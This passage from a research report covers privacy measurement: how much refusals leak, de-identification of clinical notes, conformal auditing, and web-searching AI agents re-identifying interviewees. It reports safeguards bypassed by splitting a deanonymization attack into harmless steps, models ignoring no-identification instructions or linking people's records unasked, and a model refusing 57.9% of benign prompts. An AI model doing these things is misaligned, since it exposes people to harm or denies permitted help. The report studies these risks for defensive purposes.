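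*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction, keeping the refusal but steering the rest of the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives. On RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign protein-design prompts in May 2026. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in the same way, that rate is hard to reconcile with the aim of helping as far as safety permits. Some of those replies may have contained useful alternatives, but an explicit refusal with good advice attached would still count as a direct refusal.

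### Measuring what a reader learns from a refusal

One can measure how much a refusal changes what a reader believes, regardless of its form. Suppose four people have applied for a job, and an outsider asks a member of the hiring committee who got it. She replies that she can't discuss it until the new colleague has moved from Lyon.

Before asking, the outsider gave each candidate a 25% chance. He knows that one of them works in Lyon and isn't sure where the others live, so his confidence in that candidate rises to 70%. If she is indeed the one who got the job, the refusal has conveyed

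$$\log_2\frac{0.70}{0.25}=\log_2 2.8\approx 1.5\text{ bits}$$

Each bit of information doubles the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. Naming the candidate would have raised that probability from 25% to 100%, which is 2 bits, so the refusal gave away about three quarters of the secret. A check for refusal phrases would pass it, and so would a check for the candidate's name. An outsider who knew nothing about where the candidates lived would have learned nothing from the refusal about which of them it was.

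The 1.5 bits apply to a case where the reader leaned the right way. A reader who is 70% confident, and whose confidence is well founded, will be wrong 30% of the time. If the other three candidates are left with 10% each, then in those cases the probability of the right answer has fallen from 25% to 10%, and the refusal has misled him. The average over many such refusals is

$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.70}{0.25}+0.3\log_2\frac{0.10}{0.25}\approx 0.64\text{ bits}$$

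A tester should therefore average over many questions and include the negative values. In this example, reporting only the refusals that leaked information would make the model look more than twice as leaky as it is.

A refusal can reveal more information when there are more candidates. If a consignee could be any of 1,000 equally likely companies, a refusal that quotes the name conveys $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. A hint that narrows the field to ten companies conveys 6.6 bits, although the reader still has only a 10% chance of guessing correctly. It is therefore best to report the final probability alongside the bits, because a shortlist may not help someone who needs the exact name but gives an investigator with time to check ten companies nearly everything they need.

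To run this test on a model, a tester would ask readers how likely they think each possible protected value is, before and after they see the refusal. The readers could be people or another language model, with the background knowledge that the test assumes. Readers may change their minds just from thinking about the question again, so the tester would also have to subtract what they gain from the refusals of a model that never had the protected value, as with repeated sampling.

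The measure suits facts with a single right answer, such as a name or a date. It would be much harder to apply to the partial answers in RefusalBench, because a laboratory procedure has many steps and a reader can get some of them right and still fail. A tester would need experts to judge which missing steps the reader could fill in alone.

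## Medical notes with the identifiers removed

The refusal that mentioned Lyon gave the job away only to someone who knew where the candidates lived. A medical note with the patient's name blanked out can fail in the same way. Hospitals share notes for research and for training models, and first they have to remove whatever identifies the patient. Suppose a doctor writes this about an invented patient:

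> Joan Pettit, 58, a church organist from Decorah, Iowa, has had a tremor in her left hand since March 4. Her left wrist is stiff. She has stopped driving. She drinks half a bottle of wine most evenings. Her brother has Parkinson's disease.

Joan's name is a direct identifier, which points to one person by itself, like a phone number or a social security number. Her age, job and town are indirect identifiers, since each fits many people, but perhaps only Joan fits all three. ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans, according to a calculation from 2000 cited in *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

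The US health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. They can have an expert judge the risk, or they can use the Safe Harbor method and remove 18 kinds of identifier, which *HIPAA De-Identification Standard (45 CFR 164.514(a)-(b))* summarises:

- names, places smaller than a state (with an exception for the first three ZIP digits of populous areas), and every part of a date except the year
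- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Under the regulation, as printed in the eCFR (the government's online legal code), the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or combined with other information.

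Under this rule, the hospital must remove Joan's name, her town and the day her tremor began. It can keep her age and state. Her job is harder to classify, because an occupation can fall under the last item on the list. Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* gives the health department's example, "current President of State University". Thousands of people play the organ in churches, so the hospital could probably keep Joan's job in the notes unless it knew that the job identified her.

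### How automatic tools find identifiers

The oldest tools use rules and dictionaries. A rule might look for three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, and a dictionary lists common names. Later tools use named-entity recognition (NER), in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that are names, places or dates. Newer ones give a large language model the note and written instructions. The tool then replaces what it found with asterisks, a label or an invented substitute. Joan's note might come out like this:

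> XXX, 58, a church organist from XXX, Iowa, has had a tremor in her left hand since XXX. Her left wrist is stiff. She has stopped driving. She drinks half a bottle of wine most evenings. Her brother has Parkinson's disease.

Older tools sometimes find more names than newer ones. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a trained model found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from a different source than its training notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

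Developers usually report recall, the share of listed identifiers that a tool removes, which depends heavily on what is on the list. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a tool for Greek medical text, compares its results with those of a Llama model that removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from German clinical letters. The German test counted only the patient's name, date of birth, number and address. Of the 271 identifiers the Greek tool missed, 254 were dates of care or identifiers of institutions, which the German test would not have counted.

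### What a neighbour could learn about Joan

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured what a reader could still learn from sanitized text. Their assumed reader has the whole released collection and knows a few facts about one person, from social media, public records or personal acquaintance. The test has four steps:

1. A language model splits the original record into claims that each contain one piece of information.
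2. The experimenter picks three claims at random to serve as the reader's knowledge, and a model paraphrases them, since an acquaintance would not know the doctor's wording. Joan's neighbour might know that she plays for Sunday services, that she gave up her car and that a sibling has Parkinson's.
3. A search program compares the meaning of each known fact with every claim in every sanitized record. Each fact counts as a vote for the record with the closest claim, and the record with the most votes becomes the linked record.
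4. A language model rates how well the linked record supports each original claim: 1 for the same information, 2 for similar information and 3 for no support. It does this five times and the most common rating counts.

The ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged. For a record with $K$ claims and ratings $r_k$, this gives

$$\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k-1}{2}$$

A higher score, called the semantic distance, means better privacy. Suppose the program links the neighbour's facts to Joan's masked note, and consider the five claims she did not already know. Joan's age, her stiff wrist and her drinking are all still there, so each gets a 1. The claim that her tremor began on March 4 gets a 2, because the note still mentions the tremor but not the date. The claim that she lives in Decorah gets a 3. The score is

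$$\mu=\frac{0+0+0+0.5+1}{5}=0.3$$

About 70% of the information has survived, including the wine.

### Results on exam patients

The main test used MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions that each describe a patient. The last column shows how often a language model answered the questions correctly using the sanitized descriptions.

| Treatment | Word-overlap distance | Semantic distance | Exam accuracy |
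|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.15 | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure removal tool | 0.73 | 0.26 | 67% |
| Sanitizing and paraphrasing | 0.83 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Iterative anonymization | 0.81 | 0.53 | 62% |
| Replacing sensitive phrases | 0.81 | 0.55 | 62% |
| Synthetic records | 0.76 | 0.52 | 61% |
| Synthetic, differential privacy, ε = 1024 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 42% |
| Synthetic, differential privacy, ε = 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 41% |
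| Description deleted | – | – | 44% |

The paper's headline figure comes from Azure's score of 0.26, which means that 74% of the information could still be inferred after this commercial tool had removed the identifiers. Untouched text scored 0.15 rather than 0, partly because the program linked only 92% of untouched records correctly. It still linked 79% correctly after Azure had processed them. Without the released records, 20% of the information could be inferred from the three known facts, so most of the 74% came from the sanitized text.

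The word-overlap scores are much more reassuring, but they are wrong. This measure, which uses ROUGE-L both to link records and to score them, gave 0.71 to unchanged text. The paraphrased facts shared few words with the original records, so the program often linked them to the wrong record and then found little overlap.

A better search program, which gives more weight to rare words, lowered the score for untouched text to 0.28 and the score for Azure from 0.73 to 0.34, so most of Azure's apparent privacy had come from a bad search. But the score for the paraphrased records fell only to 0.66, still twice the semantic distance. If a tool rewrites Joan's drinking as "has several glasses of wine a night", the neighbour learns the same thing from different words.

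Azure scored 0.99 out of 1 on another surface test. The test checked how many of the identifiers in the original had disappeared, but it used Azure's own detector to find them, so it didn't count any that Azure had failed to recognise.

### When a surviving fact is a leak

The 74% is not the share of patients' secrets that a stranger could learn. The exam patients are invented, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could identify a real person. The experimenters also took the reader's three facts from the records themselves, and many were laboratory results or examination findings that an acquaintance would be unlikely to know. The program linked 82% of the Azure records correctly when given the last three claims in each record, which are often of this kind, but only 62% when given the first three, which usually include age, sex and the main complaint.

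A useful medical note should also keep medical facts. Researchers studying tremor need to know that Joan's wrist is stiff, and that fact harms her only if someone can tell the note is about her. The semantic distance gives every claim the same weight. Deleting either the stiff wrist or the wine would raise Joan's score from 0.3 to 0.5, although she would probably care much more about deleting the wine.

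Xin and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a leak depends on context, and that their measure suits medical conditions better than social security numbers. It would help to report separately how often the reader finds the right record and how many sensitive facts that record then reveals. Tools that rewrite notes also need an accuracy check because, according to *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), they can change clinically relevant facts.

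The result does not depend entirely on exam patients. When the team ran the same test on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Azure again left 74% of the information inferable. However, 35% could be inferred from the known facts alone, more than for the exam patients.

### Synthetic records

A hospital can train a language model on all its notes and release new notes written by the model, instead of masking Joan's note. Xin and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small older model. For each MedQA record, they gave the model the exam question and answer and had it write a new patient description. By their measure, 48% of the original information could still be inferred.

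That figure is harder to interpret than Azure's, because a synthetic record doesn't describe a real patient. The program linked the original record of a 58-year-old smoker with chronic bronchitis to a synthetic record of a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, and the team listed "middle-aged man" and "indication of lung disease" among the leaks. Two patients with lung disease could easily have that much in common by chance. To measure what the model had learned from one patient, a tester would have to retrain it without that patient's record and compare the results, as with the retrained reference in unlearning.

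Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this difference. Let $D$ be the hospital's notes, $D'$ the same notes without Joan's, and $M$ the whole procedure of training a model and writing synthetic notes. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the released notes would have been almost as likely if Joan had never visited the hospital. In practice, developers limit how much each record can change the model in a training step, then add random noise to the change.

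With differential privacy, the share of information that could still be inferred fell from 48% to between 8% and 10%. Giving the reader more facts did not help. But the synthetic descriptions became so poor that a language model answered the exam questions slightly less accurately with them than without any description. One described a man in good general health with no abnormalities, then listed widespread tenderness and an abdominal mass. Coherence ratings fell from 3.48 out of 5 to 2.23 at $\varepsilon=1024$ and 2.04 at $\varepsilon=3$.

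The mathematical guarantee cannot explain the improvement at $\varepsilon=1024$. At $\varepsilon=3$, Joan's note can make an output up to about 20 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=1024$, that factor has 445 digits, so the formula rules out almost nothing. The protection there probably came from the noise and from how little the model had learned. Some of the low leakage may also be due to text too incoherent to support any claim.

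The team tested only one way of training with differential privacy and expects newer methods to do better. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes a method designed for clinical notes that sets one privacy limit for the diagnosis codes and another for the text. Three licensed physicians judged the quality of the notes.

### RAT-Bench and the one-in-five rule

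Krčo and colleagues come closer to measuring whether a reader can tell who a text is about, which is the legal question. They took real combinations of traits from US census data, added invented names, addresses and numbers, and had GPT-4.1 write medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts around them. Each text with explicit identifiers contained one direct identifier and five indirect ones. After a tool anonymized the text, GPT-4.1 tried to infer the details. The team kept this older model as the attacker partly because GPT-5 often refused to guess.

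The risk for each text is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the attacker recovers a direct identifier}\\ \kappa & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is the estimated probability that a person in the US population who matches the recovered indirect identifiers is the right one. If three people match, it is about one in three. A record counts as re-identified if $R$ is above one in five.

A reader who learned only that Joan is a woman in her fifties from Iowa would be far from that threshold, but one who also learned her exact date of birth and her job would probably be over it. Her drinking and her stiff wrist would not count toward it.

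The table shows the percentage of records re-identified. The language models used either Anthropic's PII Purifier prompt, which is a general instruction to remove personal information, or the Rescriber prompt, which includes a list of categories. The table leaves out a tool that adds noise word by word.

| Tool | Stated plainly | Stated in unusual forms | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
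| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GliNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1, PII Purifier | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PII Purifier | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PII Purifier | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber | 36% | 63% | 25% |

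Azure had the worst semantic score of any removal tool on MedQA but did best on explicit identifiers in RAT-Bench. These results are compatible because Azure removes names, places and dates but leaves the medical history. RAT-Bench doesn't penalise leaving that history, and MedQA's exam descriptions contain few direct identifiers to remove. Azure also deleted a lot of harmless text in RAT-Bench. When identifiers appeared in their usual form, GPT-4.1 with the PII Purifier prompt preserved the text better at a similar risk.

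When identifiers were written plainly, most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones. The tools generally caught phone numbers but missed combinations of indirect identifiers. Many tools, especially those based on named-entity recognition (NER), also missed direct identifiers written in unusual forms.

The team chose people whose five indirect identifiers gave at least a 90% chance of picking them out, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary patients. Each column also rests on only 100 texts, so small differences could be due to chance, such as UniNER's 37% for implied identifiers compared with 32% for untouched text.

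Xin and colleagues also tested iterative anonymization, in which one language model guesses personal details from the text, another rewrites the text to prevent those guesses, and the cycle repeats. The method worked much better when the team gave it the exact list of 15 attributes in the benchmark. With the full list, re-identification fell to 2% for plain identifiers and 18% for unusual forms. With a random five of the attributes, the rates were 44% and 64%. A hospital doesn't know which detail a neighbour will recognise, so the second result is probably more realistic.

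*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools on a Malaysian version of the benchmark. In Malaysian English, OpenAI's Privacy Filter left 18% of people re-identifiable when identifiers appeared plainly and 59% when they took unusual forms. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the PII Purifier prompt were 21% and 24%. In Bahasa Malaysia, Privacy Filter's rates rose to 42% and 83%. Presidio left an average of 40% of people re-identifiable even though it destroyed most of the text, scoring 0.17 out of 1 for similarity to the original.

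### Identifiers missing from the answer key

Every identifier in RAT-Bench's texts is known because it was put there deliberately. In real notes, people have to mark the identifiers by hand, and they miss some. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 notes from the cancer service of a children's hospital in Houston. (PHI is protected health information.) Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers, which served as the answer key. TiDE, a tool built for medical notes, found 75.9% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0%.

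Many of the identifiers that Sonnet missed were local, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the team named these categories in the instructions, the number missed fell from 61 to 13. The models also removed 414 items that were not in the answer key, and the scoring had counted these as errors. An expert checked 49 of them in the ten notes with the most disagreement and judged them all to be real identifiers.

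The team then marked every occurrence of the terms in those ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet's recall with the standard instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output had not changed. When the instructions named the local categories, recall was 98.0%. These figures exaggerate the problem for the whole collection because the team chose the notes with the largest discrepancies. The improved instructions also came from studying errors in the same collection.

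The team argues that a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment could together identify a child, although a building name alone does not. They cite an earlier study of discharge records from Washington State. The records contained no names or addresses but included the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor. The researcher used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

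### Conformal privacy auditing

A re-identification rate measures how often one attack succeeds on one set of texts. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee for new texts of the same kind. The method produces a shortlist of people each released document might describe, built to include the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

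The auditor first specifies an attacker and a pool of candidates. For a document $x$, the attacker gives each candidate $y$ a probability $p(y\mid x)$. A candidate's score is the total probability of everyone whom the attacker considers at least as likely:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{y':\,p(y'\mid x)\ge p(y\mid x)}p(y'\mid x)$$

The auditor calculates this score for the correct person in each of $n$ documents whose subjects are known. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th lowest of these scores, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. The shortlist for a new document contains every candidate whose score is at most $\hat q$.

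Suppose a hospital uses 100 known notes and accepts an error rate of 5%. The cut-off is the 96th-lowest score, say 0.90. For Joan's note, the attacker gives Joan a probability of 50% and four other patients 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The scores are the running totals 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. Three are below the cut-off, so Joan and two others are on the shortlist. The hospital might decide that three candidates are too few and remove more detail.

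The guarantee is

$$\Pr(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $Y$ is the right person and $C(X)$ is the shortlist. It is an average over documents, so it does not promise 95% for Joan's note in particular. It also says only that the right person is probably on the list. It doesn't limit how confidently the attacker can choose among the people there.

That makes a long shortlist much weaker evidence of safety than a short one is of danger. In a test on anonymized descriptions of famous people, the attacker's first guess was right 47% of the time, even though the median shortlist had 120 names. A data holder who treated 120 candidates as safe would release descriptions that this attacker could identify almost half the time. Huang and colleagues warn that the probability of re-identification is not one divided by the length of the list.

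The length of the shortlist of names also depends on what the attacker knows. For 1,268 court cases, an attacker with only basic metadata about each case usually couldn't rule anyone out. With keywords from the cases, the median shortlist for the same documents had one name.

The guarantee holds only if the right person is in the pool. In one test, the team kept only the 50 most likely candidates. This left out the right person 16% of the time, so the shortlists included them for only 84% of documents. The new documents and the attacker must also resemble those used to set the cut-off. In a test on blog authors, the team set the cut-off for an attacker with ten known posts per author, then applied it to an attacker with only one per author. The shortlists included the right author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%.

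The experiments covered court cases, biographies and blogs, so a hospital would have to calibrate the method on its own notes. It would also have to recalibrate whenever the assumed attacker changed, for instance from a program that searches a fixed list of patients to an AI agent that searches the web.

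## Interview transcripts re-identified by AI agents

Most of the tests on medical notes gave the reader a fixed set of records or traits. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can search the web and choose its next search based on what it finds, can look for the person on its own. In December 2025, a computer scientist tried this on interviews with real people.

Anthropic (2025) published the interviews on December 4 to introduce Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses its model Claude to conduct interviews. Claude had interviewed 1,250 people about how they use AI at work, for about 10 to 15 minutes each. The participants included 1,000 people from a general sample of occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 from the sciences. Anthropic had removed some details, such as names and the titles of publications, and said that the participants had consented to the release.

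### Six scientists matched to their work

Tianshi Li of Northeastern University had her first results within a day and wrote to Anthropic on December 5. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), she describes the attack only in outline, to avoid helping anyone repeat it. She worked on the interviews with scientists, using one language model to pick out the 24 that mentioned a published work. An agent then searched for publications that fitted each interview and returned a ranked list of candidates, each with a confidence rating and short reasons for and against it. Li repeated the search until it produced no new "very high" ratings.

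Li matched six of the 24 interviews to specific works. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. She also tried typing requests into ordinary chat services with web search, which worked about as well. The models' safeguards did not stop her, because she could split the attack into steps that each looked harmless.

Finding the publication doesn't always identify the interviewee, since a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Some of Li's matches were theses or dissertations, which have only one author.

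### Why a research project identifies people

Suppose a biologist tells the interviewer that she studies whether salt from winter roads makes freshwater shrimp shed their shells late, and that she measured the shells with a scanner borrowed from a dentist. Hundreds of groups might study freshwater shrimp, but probably only one has borrowed a dental scanner. Deleting her name and the title of her paper from the transcript doesn't remove these details. The published abstract might use terms like "de-icing runoff" and "delayed ecdysis" and share almost no words with the interview, but a language model can still recognise that they describe the same project.

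The interview format drew out such details. Claude asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, then asked follow-up questions. In several of the interviews Li studied, the scientist's later answers made the project identifiable. Li said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that people share information gradually when an AI questions them and may not realise how much they have shared.

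In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make the same point by comparing chats with search logs. A search for "knee pain" reveals little, but an assistant that asks how the injury happened may soon learn when, where and during which sport. Their agent also linked six of the scientist interviews to specific people, in one case by matching the interviewee's research philosophy to nearly identical wording on a public profile. Neither team has published the names, so readers can't tell whether both teams identified the same six interviews.

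### Checking the matches

Li's agent rated seven interview matches "very high", and she compared each transcript with the matched publication. For six, the methods, results, timeline and make-up of the team all fitted. She rejected the seventh because the project was probably still under review, so there was no paper to find. The agent had instead found earlier papers by largely the same authors, with methods that led towards the project in the interview. Li thinks this interviewee could still become identifiable, especially once the paper comes out.

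Agreement on so many details is strong evidence that the matches are correct, but only the participants could confirm them. Other researchers cannot check Li's judgement, because she withheld the evidence to protect the people concerned.

Ko and colleagues could check their agent's answers in one case. They masked names and email addresses in 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users, and gave the conversations to the agent. It correctly named one member. Most of the other conversations supported only a broad guess.

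### What the participants had agreed to

Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised anyone who wanted anonymity not to share identifying information. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description and, as of January 8, 2026, had done nothing further. A spokesperson told Northeastern University that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where participants expect anonymity.

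If the participants understood all this, the redaction broke no promise, because Anthropic had not made one, but Li doubts that they did. Anthropic has not published the full consent process, and the script for the general workforce interviews included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic may have meant only that it would not attach names, but a participant could easily have thought it meant that nobody would find out who had said what. The line is weaker evidence about the scientists, since it comes from a different group's script.

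The advice not to share identifying information also works only if people can recognise it. A scientist who would never give a name might not realise that describing an experiment can identify them, particularly when the interviewer has just asked about it. Identification could have harmed some of the scientists Li found, who doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might not allow.

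Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses from interviews completed since March 23, 2026, in line with the choices participants make during the session.

### Larger studies of the same attack

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried a simpler attack on the same transcripts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026). They summarised the interviews of 33 scientists who had talked about past research and asked an agent to identify each one, without splitting the task into harmless-looking steps. The agent named 11 people and refused or abstained on the other 22. The team rejected two of the names because the transcripts contradicted the academic profiles, which left nine. They believe they found 50% more people than Li but acknowledge that nobody can fully verify either result.

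The researchers tested the agent on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that the results could be verified. They first removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67%, and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had not been hiding, so the rate would probably be lower for people who were. Even so, Daniel Paleka, a member of the team, told CyberScoop (*LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*) that people can no longer assume that nobody will spend hours or days investigating them.

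An attacker who works through a whole dataset has a further problem. Many of the people in it may have left no public trace to match, and any name the attacker gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues write the share of names that are right as

$$\text{precision}(\pi)=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+\pi\,\text{FMR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPIR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who have a match at all. TPR is the share of those people whom the attack names correctly, and FMR the share whom it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Suppose these three rates are 50%, 2% and 1%. If everyone has a match, 96% of the names are right. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 33% are right.

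The team tested this on Reddit accounts that they had split into an earlier and a later half. They report that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find 9% of the matches while keeping 90% of its answers correct. This result needs more support, because it requires a false-alarm rate of at most about one in a million, and the team tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if none of those accounts caused a false alarm, the true rate could be 0.06%, and then fewer than 2% of the answers would be correct.

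### AgentDoxx

In *AGENTDOXX* (October 2026), Wen and Li extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. Their first search gave high-confidence answers for 124, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. They repeated the search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 interviews, or 3.4% of the total. Repeating the search filters out lucky guesses, but a match can still be wrong if the agent makes the same mistake three times.

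Because nobody knows who gave the real interviews, the researchers also made 822 synthetic ones. Each draws on public information about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit under their own name. A language model wrote the interviews, and the researchers redacted names and other direct identifiers. People who tried to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

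The five best of 15 configurations (a model with particular settings) identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. This is not an estimate for ordinary people, since everyone in the set had sought publicity. The details of how the agents succeeded are more informative:

- Once the right name appeared somewhere in the search results, the agent chose it 91% of the time. The hard part was finding the right page.
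- Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the people without any web search, from what they remembered of their training data.
- Professors were the easiest to identify with high confidence, at 51% on average, and actors the hardest, at 6%. A professor's institution, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same credits.
- In six configurations, keeping only the high-confidence names raised the share that were correct from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong answers without knowing the right ones.

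Mistakes can also do harm. When the right name was in the results but the agent did not choose it, the agent named another specific person 82% of the time. A stranger could then be blamed for what the interviewee said.

### Masking names and telling agents not to look

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews, each already identified by at least one configuration. Masking names with Presidio, one of the tools tested on medical notes, still left 85.3% of the interviews identifiable by at least one of 12 attackers. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. However, several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors, and the altered interviews would give researchers false facts.

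An instruction not to identify anyone lowered average accuracy further, to 21.6%, but some models did not follow it. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its search had already returned the name. In 58%, the answer still described the person, for instance by occupation, institution and research area. A check for names would pass these answers, although anyone could use the description to search for the person. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can also leave the instruction out.

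A privacy instruction may be more useful when the user isn't trying to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten records each, one anonymized, with exactly one person in both. When the user asked only an ordinary analytical question, Claude 4.5 still linked that person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction lowered Claude's rate to 7%, while its task completion rate fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked about a particular person, the same instruction cut Claude's task completion rate from 99% to 45%.

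### Rewriting a transcript against an agent

In May 2026, Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, presented a system called AURA that tries to remove what an agent could use and keep the rest. It works in three stages:

1. A model with web search reads the transcript and lists details that could identify the speaker. It adds these to eight standard attributes, such as age, location and occupation.
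2. AURA runs iterative anonymization on the listed attributes, with a simulated attacker making the guesses. It then compares the result with the original and blanks out every passage that changed.
3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks only. A simulated attacker scores how much each version reveals, a second model scores how much useful content it has lost, and AURA picks a version, putting privacy first.

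The simulated attacker in the last two stages has no web search, because running a full agent in every round would cost too much. The team used real search agents for the final test, on 53 of Anthropic's transcripts that they had been able to link to one person or a small group. (The stricter rule in *AGENTDOXX* gave 43.)

To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each speaker, such as being a chemist, with facts about what the speaker said, such as distrusting AI summaries. They then counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a language model could still recover. The table's middle columns show how many of the 53 transcripts each attacker re-identified.

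| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| Iterative anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| Single rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Single rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
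| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Word-by-word noise, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Word-by-word noise, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

Most of AURA's privacy advantage came from the first stage. With only the eight standard attributes, AURA did about as well as iterative anonymization alone. Filling in blanks instead of rewriting everything seems to have preserved more content, but the gain of 6.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 12.7, so the true gain could be very small.

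About a quarter of the pairs were lost. Of the facts about what people said about AI, 96% to 98% were still recoverable, so the loss was mainly in who had said it. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know what people in general think of AI, but it would matter more to someone comparing chemists with physicists.

AURA offers no mathematical guarantee. Even its best result, 0 of 53, is compatible with a true re-identification rate as high as 5.5% at the 95% confidence level. Wen and Li found that the same agent can name different candidates each time it runs, so some transcripts might have escaped re-identification even without rewriting. Their October tests used newer attackers but did not include AURA.

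### Why the risk grows after release

A published transcript can become easier to re-identify as more information appears elsewhere. The interview that Li could not match in December 2025 could become identifiable when a journal publishes the paper, even if the transcript and the agent stay the same. Future agents may also get access to paywalled papers and private databases. The agents in *AGENTDOXX* usually succeeded once they had found the right page, so better search alone could expose many more people.

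The models are improving too. Before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, used web search to identify 42.0% of the people in the 143 synthetic interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Some of that difference may be due to the older model's small size. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen expects future models to perform better at lower cost.

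Re-identification can remain a risk long after data is released. In 2006, the internet company AOL published its users' search histories without their names. Twenty years later, Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, leaving out any in which users had searched for their own names. For ten of them, a web-searching agent proposed an identity that the team could support with public evidence. Those people's searches about illness, debt or family trouble could now be linked to them.

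The ICO's advice to repeat the motivated intruder test from time to time is therefore sensible, but a data holder who finds a new problem cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A data holder who keeps the text and controls access to it has more room to respond. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies of Claude usage through its privacy-preserving analysis tool, and it audited the data it shared with them. A company can tighten such access for later studies as attacks improve.

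## Scrambled sentences restored by language models

Word-by-word noise replaces each word at random, with words of similar meaning more likely to be chosen. In the tests of AURA, the stricter setting of this method stopped every re-identification but left no useful content. The resulting text looks damaged, and a data holder could easily mistake the damage for protection.

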